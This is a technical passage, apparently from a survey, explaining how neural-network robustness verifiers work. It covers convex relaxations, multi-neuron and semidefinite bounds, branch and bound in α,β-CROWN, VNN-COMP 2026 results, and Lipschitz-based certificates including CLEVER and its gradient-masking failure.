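The linear bounds only show that y₁ + y₂ is at most x₁ + 2ε. They put y₁ + y₂ − x₁ at up to 2ε, so for ε above 0.3 the verifier must allow r to reach 2ε − 0.6. The bound on the margin becomes

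1.2 − 3ε − (2ε − 0.6) = 1.8 − 5ε,

and the certified radius falls from 0.4 to 0.36. Intervals do worse. They put y₁ + y₂ at up to 4ε and −x₁ at up to ε, so r can reach 5ε − 0.6, and the certified radius falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

Tang describes verifiers that lie between these two. One, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals to bound the hidden neurons and a single backward pass to bound the final margin. On the small network it matches the linear bounds, because the intervals there are exact for each neuron's input. With the third neuron, it starts from the interval limit of 5ε − 0.6, and the looser upper line on r reduces its radius to 0.27.

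| Method | Radius, original network | Radius with the third neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Intervals for hidden limits, linear bound for the margin | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Linear bounds throughout | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| True radius | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The third neuron never turns on, yet it reduces the certified radius by a tenth for the fully linear method and by about a third for the other two methods. This can happen at many more neurons in a deep network. A larger ε worsens the effect because it makes more neurons unstable and every triangle bigger.

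### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN and similar methods only approximate the linear program that uses a triangle relaxation for every unstable neuron, so solving that program exactly might have closed much of the gap. In 2019, Salman and colleagues tested this. They first proved that a large family of existing verifiers, including those that use the problem's mathematical dual, can never give a better bound than this program. They then solved it on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using separate linear programs to bound every hidden neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years.

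The table shows some of their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, given as certified accuracy (100% minus the error bounds they report). The fast bound approximates the linear program without solving it. The exact solver represents every ReLU as an on/off choice and had a one-hour time limit.

| Training | ε | Fast bound | Best layer-wise relaxation | Exact solver | Accuracy under PGD |
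|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.63% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 84.14% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 86.61% |

On the first two networks, solving the relaxed program to optimality gains about 10 percentage points. The exact solver gains a further 17 points on the first and 27 on the second, even though it ran out of time on many images. Much of the gap therefore comes from the triangle relaxation itself, and better optimisation cannot remove that part.

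On the network trained for certification, by contrast, even the fast bound comes within four points of the exact answer. But such training can reduce accuracy. For a version trained at ε = 0.3, the relaxation certifies 39.83% of images and the exact solver 40.15%, but the network classifies only 60.78% of unaltered images correctly.

The attack distances mentioned earlier, which were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, come from normally and adversarially trained MNIST networks. The ratio was below 1.5 on MNIST networks trained for certification and between 1.5 and 2 on all CIFAR-10 networks. These ratios come from only ten images per dataset, and a weak attack would inflate them, so the comparison with the exact solver is stronger evidence.

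Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to methods that relax each ReLU separately, using only its summed input z. They suggested ways around it, including relaxing a ReLU together with the weighted sum before it and considering several neurons jointly.

### Looking inside the weighted sum

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues took up the first of these ideas a year later. The triangle treats all inputs with the same z alike, whereas their relaxation also uses the individual numbers that make up z. In the small network, x₁ is at most ε, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most x₂ + ε. For the same reason, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most ε − x₂. Adding these gives

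y₁ + y₂ ≤ (x₂ + ε) + (ε − x₂) = 2ε,

which is exact, so the certified radius is the true 0.6. The method still handles one neuron at a time.

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but the researchers found a way to identify the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their slower algorithm solves the triangle program, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for each neuron and solving again. Their faster one starts with a DeepPoly pass and then replaces upper lines with better ones where it can.

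They tested both on the first 1,000 test images for each network, leaving out misclassified ones. The table gives the number of images certified for three of their seven networks and the average time per image. The last row gives the number of images on which an attack failed.

| Method | MNIST, normal training, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, training for certification, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, adversarial training, ε = 2/255 |
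|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 201 (50.5 s) | 743 (24.9 s) | 373 (38.1 s) |
| New relaxation, fast | 279 (8.7 s) | 691 (16.3 s) | 390 (15.3 s) |
| New relaxation, linear program | 429 (136.7 s) | 771 (102.0 s) | 398 (104.8 s) |
| Not broken by attack | 842 | 831 | 482 |

The fast version certified more images than the full triangle program on six of the seven networks, and took less time on all of them. The 2019 barrier therefore limited only one family of relaxations, and modest extra computation could exceed it. But on the normally trained network in the table, even the slower version certified only about half the images on which the attack failed.

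The third neuron of the small network shows one reason why a gap remains. At the input (0, 0), both first-layer neurons output 0, but the new inequalities still allow each to output ε. The term y₁ + y₂ − x₁ can therefore appear to reach 2ε, so the verifier again treats r as unstable. The certified radius is 0.45, which is larger than the 0.36 from triangles but still below 0.6.

### Bounding several neurons jointly

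Multi-neuron relaxations add constraints that link the outputs of several neurons. For the two first-layer neurons of the small network, the best joint constraint is

y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + ε.

This constraint holds because y₁ + y₂ − x₁ never exceeds ε. It limits the sum to 2ε, which gives the true radius of 0.6. It also proves that the third neuron stays off, so the radius remains 0.6 with that neuron included. On the normally trained network in the table above, an earlier multi-neuron verifier called kPoly certified 441 images, slightly more than the 429 certified by the slower new method.

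Joint constraints over larger groups of neurons can only tighten the bounds, so it might seem that large enough groups would always give the exact answer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that they do not. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and a first layer with the outputs

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5),  u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

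The rest of the network computes f = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, using two ReLUs for each absolute value.

The true minimum of f is 1. If both first-layer neurons are on, then u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so f is at least 2 − 1 = 1. If either neuron is off, its output is 0 and its absolute-value term in f alone contributes 1.

A convex relaxation cannot establish this. The input (−1, −1) produces the outputs (2, 0), and (−1, 1) produces (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both outputs also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces (1, 1), and f is 0 there. Constraints on later layers cannot exclude this point, because they only describe how those layers respond to the values they receive. The relaxed lower bound is therefore at most 0, even if the relaxation treats all the neurons in each layer jointly and as tightly as possible. If the margin were f − 0.5, the prediction would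 hold throughout the square, but no relaxation of this kind could certify it. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

A relaxation that spans several layers at once could handle this network. Mao and colleagues therefore separate its two halves with layers that only copy their inputs. With enough copying layers, no group of layers that the relaxation treats together covers both halves, so the argument still holds. Because this works for any relaxation that spans a fixed fraction of the network's depth, even 99%, they call the limit a universal convex barrier. A relaxation of all the layers together would be exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

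They also show two ways to make the best layer-wise relaxation complete. One is to rewrite the network. Every ReLU network has an equivalent one on which this relaxation gives exact bounds. The equivalent network has extra neurons that carry information about the input to later layers. For example, a network can compute the maximum of two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation only limits the ReLU to at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so it gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output, although the true maximum is 1. If a second neuron passes x₂ forward, a joint relaxation can use the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and the bound becomes exactly 1. For general networks, however, computing the relaxation on the rewritten network may be intractable.

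The other way is to split the input region into convex pieces whose images stay convex through every layer. In the example, the square is split according to which first-layer neurons are on. No piece produces both (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the relaxation no longer includes the point (1, 1) and its minimum is 1 again. Mao and colleagues prove that the best multi-neuron relaxation never needs more pieces than there are on/off patterns in the region, whereas a single-neuron relaxation needs at least that many in the worst case.

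The incompleteness theorem concerns networks built to make a relaxation fail. It does not show how much precision joint constraints lose on trained networks, which has to be measured experimentally.

### Relaxations published in 2026

Tighter bounds take longer to compute. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) measured when the extra time is worthwhile. They select the two or three neurons in one layer whose relaxation seems to loosen the final bound most, and compute joint constraints only for those. The number of constraints they consider rises quickly with group size, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four.

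The method was added to the verifier Marabou and tested on 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks with various activation functions, with just under four hours allowed for each. Starting from ordinary DeepPoly bounds, Marabou settled 202 queries. With the selected joint constraints it settled 301, but with joint constraints on nearly all neurons it settled only 94, because computing them took too much of the time. In one group of 36 queries, however, constraints on nearly all neurons settled every query, compared with 29 for the selected constraints and 10 for DeepPoly. The tightest bounds were thus the most useful in the few cases where the verifier had time to compute them.

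Semidefinite relaxations start by rewriting y = ReLU(z) as the equivalent conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. A linear program cannot express the last condition because it multiplies unknowns. A semidefinite program therefore adds a new variable for every product of two unknowns and requires the resulting table of products to be positive semidefinite, meaning that the square of any weighted sum of the unknowns, calculated from the table, is never negative. These variables let the relaxation track how neurons vary together, but their number grows with the square of the number of neurons.

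Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, strengthen the standard semidefinite relaxation by also requiring the product of two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two neurons of the small network, they show that the added conditions exclude output combinations that the standard relaxation allows. On random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, their bound matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. The standard relaxation left significant gaps between its bound and the exact answer, and these grew as the networks became wider or deeper. It is still unknown whether the stronger relaxation stays this tight on large, trained networks.

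Their work also shows how a faster calculation can put the guarantee at risk. A direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons, so they use a compressed form of the problem with far fewer variables. The compressed form can have local minima, points that are lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall. A valid bound has to be the lowest value over the whole relaxed set. If the solver stops at a local minimum, the number it returns may lie above the network's true minimum margin, and the verifier could issue a false certificate. The researchers therefore run a separate check that the solution is the global minimum, and in their experiments no wrong solution passed the check. But the check currently solves a semidefinite program as large as the original, so guaranteed bounds are not yet faster to compute.

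The largest gains in certified accuracy are for ℓ2 balls, which boxes approximate poorly. The smallest box around a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "geometric loss" for the looseness that comes from replacing the true set of values with a larger shape. They distinguish it from functional loss, which arises when the lines that bound the ReLUs are not the best ones for that shape. By their analysis, α-CROWN has no functional loss within each layer's box, so all its looseness there comes from the box.

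An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, adds to the box an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates. But a layer's weights usually tilt the true set, and an upright ellipsoid can be far too wide when it has to enclose a narrow, tilted one. The new method keeps the tilted shape and chooses the slopes of the lines to suit it. Doing this exactly would require a large semidefinite condition at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace that condition with a stricter one that is easier to compute, so the bound is still sound but somewhat looser.

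The table shows certified accuracy on four networks trained without controlling their Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. The last column gives accuracy under PGD.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | New relaxation | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
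| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

On the last network, the average time per image rose from 2.5 seconds for α-CROWN to 8 for SDP-CROWN and 25 for the new relaxation. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where the older ellipsoids already fit well, the new method gained only 2 to 11.5 percentage points over SDP-CROWN. These results do not carry over directly to the ℓ∞ balls of the earlier tables, because a box describes an ℓ∞ ball exactly and so causes no initial geometric loss. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy with the new relaxation is still 24 percentage points below accuracy under attack. Combining the relaxation with a search that splits the problem into cases raised certified accuracy from 39.5% to 49%, at an average of 49 seconds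 per image.

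## Recovering precision by splitting the region into cases

Branch and bound tightens a verifier's bounds by dividing the problem into cases. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. A positive bound proves the claim. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting the parts whose bounds are not positive. It certifies the region once every part has a positive bound, and refutes the claim as soon as it finds a counterexample. Splitting helps because each part contains fewer of the network's possible behaviours, so the relaxation can approximate them more tightly.

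The method comes from general optimisation and dates from 1960. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues showed that several exact verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of it. Their general algorithm limits the smallest margin from below by the lowest lower bound among the remaining cases, and from above by the smallest margin found so far at an actual input. A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so it can drop any case whose lower bound is above zero.

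### The small network at ε = 0.5

At ε = 0.5, the small network's smallest margin is 0.2, but the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.3, so the verifier has to split the region into cases. The table shows the search, where y₂ is the output of the second neuron, ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

| Case | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 1.2 − y₁ − y₂ | −0.3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.2 − y₂ | 0.2 |
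| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.2 − (x₁ + x₂) − y₂ | −0.3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 1.2 − (x₁ + x₂) | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.2 − 2x₁ | 0.2 |

The first split fixes the sign of x₁ + x₂. In the negative half, the first neuron is off and the second outputs at most 1, so the margin is at least 0.2 and the verifier certifies this half without another split. The positive half still has a bound of −0.3. At the corner (0.5, 0.5), for example, the second neuron outputs 0, but its upper line allows 0.5. A second split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂, makes the network linear in both remaining parts, so the bounds become exact.

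Two neurons have four on/off combinations, but three final cases are enough here because the negative half needed no further split. In general, k unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, and a verifier's speed depends largely on how many of these cases it can avoid.

### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the input box into two smaller boxes. The intervals entering each neuron then shrink, so the triangles get smaller and some unstable neurons become stable. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes two rules for choosing where to cut. The simpler rule halves the longest side of the box. The other uses the linear lower bound a·x + c from the last backward pass and halves the side for which |aᵢ| times the side's length is largest, because that input affects the bound most.

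In the small network, the first linear bound is 0.2 − x₁, which does not depend on x₂. The second rule therefore keeps cutting x₁ and certifies the square with four boxes, divided at x₁ = 0, 0.25 and 0.375. The longest-side rule needs five boxes because it makes a cut on x₂ that does not help.

Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five. For a CIFAR-10 image, halving the range of every input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving the range of only one input barely changes the bounds. Bunel and colleagues found that earlier rules for splitting inputs either required too much computation for such problems or were ineffective on convolutional networks, the usual type for images, so they developed a rule for choosing which neurons to split instead. PyRAT's developers report in Ladner and colleagues that the verifier splits inputs on small networks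 and neurons on larger ones.

The choice of which neuron to split matters too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested two rules in *Beta-CROWN*. One quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. The other computes the actual bounds for a few of the best candidates before choosing, which takes longer per split but can lead to fewer splits.

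Mixed-integer programming expresses the same search in a form that general-purpose solvers accept. It gives each unstable neuron a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, together with the constraints

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uδ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The neuron is off when δ = 0, giving y = 0, and on when δ = 1, giving y = z. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, y can be at most u(z − l)/(u − l), where its two upper limits meet. This is the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver starts from this relaxation and splits it into cases by fixing δ variables at 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN uses such a solver for smaller networks and supplies it with tight limits l and u.

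### Why the method is complete, and what a time limit changes

Neuron splitting ends after at most k splits along any path, when every neuron is fixed and the network is linear. A linear program then finds the exact minimum margin for that case. If the minimum is positive, the case is proved. Otherwise, the program's solution is a real input with a margin of zero or less, which refutes the claim. A verifier with unlimited time and exact arithmetic therefore always reaches the right answer.

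This argument relies on the two straight pieces of the ReLU. A smooth function such as the sigmoid remains curved however often a verifier splits its input range. Input splitting also has a weaker guarantee. The bounds approach the true values as the boxes shrink, so the verifier will eventually prove that the minimum is positive whenever it is, but no fixed number of boxes is sure to be enough. If the minimum is zero, the search may never end.

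A verifier with a time limit is still sound, but it is no longer guaranteed to return an answer. A verifier that could bound a million cases per second would need about 1,000 seconds to go through every on/off combination of 30 unstable neurons, and each further neuron would double that time. Completeness is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier will certify in an hour. In practice, the search usually stops far short of the worst case. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* search trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five image networks, the smallest of which has 512 ReLUs.

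### How α,β-CROWN bounds each case

α,β-CROWN begins with a PGD attack and then makes one attempt to prove the claim without splitting. If both fail, it starts branch and bound, processing many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes of the lower lines, and the β to its way of using the constraints that neuron splits create.

An ordinary backward pass cannot use these constraints, because it ends by minimising a linear function over the whole input box. *Closing the Loop* points out that fixing a neuron may therefore fail to tighten the bounds. Suppose a case requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, and the backward pass gives the linear bound x₁ + x₂ + 0.1. This bound is at least 0.1 within the case, but its minimum over the whole square with ε = 0.5 is −0.9.

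Wang and colleagues subtract β(x₁ + x₂), where β is zero or positive. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative in this case, the subtraction never raises the function there, so the minimum of the new function over the square is still a valid lower bound for the case. With β = 0.5 the bound rises to −0.4, and with β = 1 it reaches 0.1. As with the α slopes, every permitted value gives a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradient steps and stop at any time.

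The same technique removes impossible cases. Suppose a combination of splits requires x₁ ≥ 0.7, although x₁ is at most 0.5 in the square. The added term, −β(x₁ − 0.7), is then at least 0.2β everywhere in the square, so a large enough β makes the bound positive. Without the split constraints, bound propagation fails to detect many such cases, so the verifier is incomplete unless it runs a slow extra check. Wang and colleagues found that their method was up to about 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

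α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that every real behaviour of the network satisfies but part of the relaxation violates. The joint constraint y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + ε from the previous section is an example. At ε = 0.5 it gives a bound of 0.2 without any splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends the backward pass to handle any such inequality and takes the inequalities from a mixed-integer solver.

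That solver is too slow for networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, according to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), which derives the inequalities from the search itself. If the verifier has certified every input for which neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, no counterexample can have that combination, and the inequality δ₁ + (1 − δ₂) ≤ 1 excludes it in all other branches. With these inequalities, certified accuracy on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks came close to accuracy under attack, so almost none of the gap left by the relaxation remained.

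A more recent addition, called Clip-and-Verify, discards parts of a case that are already proved. In the small network, the first backward pass shows that the margin is at least 0.2 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.2. The verifier can clip the square to the strip from x₁ = 0.2 to 0.5 and compute new bounds there. The new bounds prove the strip up to x₁ = 0.48, and a third pass proves the rest without any splitting. The developers told Kaulen and colleagues that clipping cut problem size and running time by more than half when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

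### Results in the 2026 contest

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 instances, each a network with a claim to prove or refute. The table compares the two leading tools with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that runs PGD and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting.

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
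| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |

SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed instances that plain CROWN could prove. On a malware benchmark without that filter, SuperSimple proved 120 claims, one fewer than α,β-CROWN.

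Two developers built Vibecheck, which placed second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Verifiers have also improved on older problems. α,β-CROWN settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished.

The overall success rate of 94% depends on the mix of problems. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of small text classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Ladner and colleagues also describe a much harder test, on six image networks trained for certification. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks and timed out on 2,994 (about 5%).

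The last column of the table below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper limit on the share of correct and stable predictions.

| Network | ε | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
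| CIFAR-10, wide | 8/255 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the other network's, but it may still be more robust, because the verifier left more of its images undecided. A ranking by certified accuracy partly reflects how easy each network is to verify.

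The contest used 60 of these tasks. α,β-CROWN solved 38 (63%), with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. The organisers deliberately included 18 tasks that had already timed out at 1,000 seconds and allowed only 360 seconds per task on average, so the 63% rate does not describe the six networks as a whole.

### What remains when time runs out

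If the search stops early, the lowest bound among all the final cases, certified or not, is still a sound lower bound on the margin over the whole region. This bound may not have improved much, because it depends only on the case with the lowest bound. For example, if the verifier stops after the first neuron split of the small network, the bound for the whole square is still −0.3, although the half with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 is certified.

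The certified cases are partial certificates, which prove that any counterexample must lie in the remaining cases, so an attack or a slower verifier can concentrate on those. They do not protect against an attacker who can choose any input in the region. They are more useful when other information restricts the input, for example when a sensor reading guarantees that x₁ is below some value and the verifier has certified that part of the box. After two cuts by the second input-splitting rule, the small network is certified for every input with x₁ up to 0.25, which is three quarters of the square.

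In the remaining quarter the lower bound is exactly zero, so the verifier must answer "unknown". Running the network at (0.5, 0) gives a margin of 0.2, so the smallest margin lies between 0 and 0.2. *E-Globe* (2026) describes a verifier that reports both limits, taking the lower one from β-CROWN and the upper one from a separate optimisation. It stops once the two are close enough or after a set number of steps.

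Partial certificates can also be combined later. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that a whole region is certified if two parts cover it and each part is either certified or shown to be impossible. A verifier can therefore resume from the unresolved cases. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the list of cases when time runs out and reuses its splits as the starting point for related questions. This usually saves time, but a very long list can slow the next search.

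Another option is to look for a smaller region that the verifier can certify in full. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a search over ε similar to the binary search in the first section. The search has a total time budget and treats a timeout as a separate outcome. When it finds a counterexample, it lowers the upper limit on the true radius to the counterexample's distance from the original example, which can be less than the ε being tested. The upper and lower limits both remain valid if the budget runs out.

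### The border between certified and open cases

The cases form a tree, and the bound first becomes positive at some point along each path from the whole problem to a final case. Ren and colleagues call these points the verdict boundary. The boundary separates certified subproblems from those not yet certified, which may be true or false. An ordinary search approaches the boundary one split at a time and computes new bounds at every step.

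Many of these steps are unnecessary if the bound keeps rising. Ren and colleagues checked whether it does in α,β-CROWN, which optimises the slopes again after a split and so can occasionally produce a lower bound. On four of the five networks, the bound never fell along 97% to 99% of paths. On the fifth, it never fell along 72% of paths, though most of the individual drops were soon reversed.

Their better method predicts where the bound will cross zero. If the bound starts at −3 and reaches −2 after four splits, a straight line through these values crosses zero after twelve, so the method fixes eight more neurons at once and tests that case. It then narrows down the crossing point and returns to the branches it skipped. A wrong prediction slows the method down but cannot produce a false certificate, because it must still prove every branch.

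On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, this reduced average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case it was 16.7% slower. The number of certified problems rose only from 364 to 373, so faster searching recovered few of the missing certificates.

Ren and colleagues also ran Oliva, a tool that directs branch and bound towards counterexamples, and it refuted 44 of the claims. α,β-CROWN had refuted only seven and left 129 unsettled. At least 37 of those 129 claims must therefore have been false, so no sound verifier could have proved them.

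## Lipschitz constants estimated too high or too low

Branch and bound may have to compute hundreds or thousands of bounds for a single image. A faster kind of certificate needs only the margin at the example and the margin's Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that the margin never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. Computing the certificate from these two numbers takes milliseconds, but the exact value of L is rarely known for a large network. An overestimate of L makes the certificates conservative, and an underestimate can make them false.

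### Dividing the margin by L

If x lies within ε of the example x₀, the definition of L gives

m(x) ≥ m(x₀) − L·ε.

The right-hand side is positive when m(x₀) > L·ε, so the prediction cannot change at any distance below m(x₀)/L. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a cone whose tip is at the example. The margin can fall no faster than the side of the cone, so it cannot reach zero before the cone does. With more than two classes, a verifier can use a separate constant for each rival class and take the smallest of the resulting radii. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a version of the result for general ℓp norms.

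L is also the largest size of the margin's gradient. For ℓ∞ distances, this size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and for ℓ2 distances it is the Euclidean length. In the small network, the gradient is (0, 0) where both neurons are off, (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) where only one is on, and (−2, 0) where both are on. The largest sum of absolute values is 2, so L = 2 for ℓ∞ distances. The margin at (0, 0) is 1.2, so the certified radius is 1.2/2 = 0.6, which equals the true radius.

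Finding L this way is impractical for a large network, so a common substitute is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. If each input of the small network changes by at most ε, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 2ε. The ReLUs never enlarge a change, and adding their two outputs can double it, so the product is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The table shows the results at (0, 0) for three values of L.

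| Value used for L | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (product of the layers) | 0.3 | Valid, but half the true radius |
| 2 (exact) | 0.6 | Exact |
| 1.5 (underestimate) | 0.8 | False: the ball contains (0.7, 0), where the margin is −0.2 |

An underestimate does not always lead to a false certificate. At (−0.5, 0) the margin is also 1.2, but both neurons are off, so the margin is constant near this point. The true ℓ∞ radius there is 0.85, because the nearest tie between the classes is at (0.35, 0.85). The exact constant certifies a radius of only 0.6, while the underestimate of 1.5 gives 0.8, which is still valid. A user who doesn't know the true radius cannot distinguish this valid certificate from the false one at (0, 0).

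### Global and local constants

A global constant holds for all inputs, so one steep region anywhere shortens the certified radius of every example. A local constant is never larger than the global one and is often smaller, but it holds only within a ball of radius R around one example. The certified radius is therefore the smaller of R and the margin divided by the local constant.

At the point (0, 1) in the small network, the margin is 0.2 and the global ℓ2 constant is 2, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 around that point, only the first neuron is on, and the gradient (−1, −1) has length √2. Using this local constant raises the certified radius to 0.2/√2 ≈ 0.141, which is the true ℓ2 radius. The cap at R is needed at points such as (−0.5, 0). Both neurons are off within an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.25 around that point, so the local constant is zero and the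 certified radius would be infinite without the cap.

The extra precision of local constants takes more computation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses global constants because a program can compute them once per network and then certify each input in milliseconds, whereas local constants have to be computed again for every input. Sound methods for bounding local constants do exist, and Murray names one, DeepJ. But in 2018, networks for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) were far too big for the available verifiers, and estimating the local constant from samples was an option that took less computation.

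### CLEVER, an estimate from sampled gradients

Weng and colleagues called their estimate the CLEVER score, short for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness". The program computes it in four steps:

1. Choose 1,024 random points in a ball around the example and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest of the 1,024 values, and repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
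3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by the estimate and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The largest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the largest one in the ball, so using it directly would tend to underestimate L. The fitted distribution is meant to correct this by extrapolating beyond the samples. Its form is based on extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, can converge to only three families of distributions. Weng and colleagues chose the family with a finite upper limit because the gradients of these networks are bounded. For nearly all images, a statistical test found no significant misfit. But a curve can fit the sampled maxima well and still end below the true maximum, especially if the steepest regions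 are too small for any sample to land in them.

Weng and colleagues checked whether any attack succeeded at a distance below the score, which would show that the score was too high. On two ImageNet networks, MobileNet and ResNet-50, this happened for at most 4% of images. On a third, Inception-v3, it happened for 15% to 25% of images under the ℓ2 norm, depending on the attack's target class. They point out that the difference between the score and the attack distance was fairly small in these cases.

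Some of the averages reported for smaller networks are more worrying. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, attacks aimed at the class ranked just behind the correct one succeeded at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.262, while the average score for the same images was 0.599. For an MNIST network with a modified ReLU, the average score exceeded the average attack distance for all three kinds of target. This can happen only if some individual scores exceed the corresponding attack distances, so some scores for these networks were also too high.

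### Masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round every input value to one of 256 levels. Images usually have only 256 levels already, so the predictions barely change. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score, even if tiny changes to an image still fool it.

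A staircase has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps, and CLEVER is meant only for functions that have one, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. If the ramps take up a billionth of the range of a single input, the function is a billion times steeper there than the original straight line. CLEVER draws 512,000 samples, but the chance that any of them would hit a ramp is only about 1 in 2,000.

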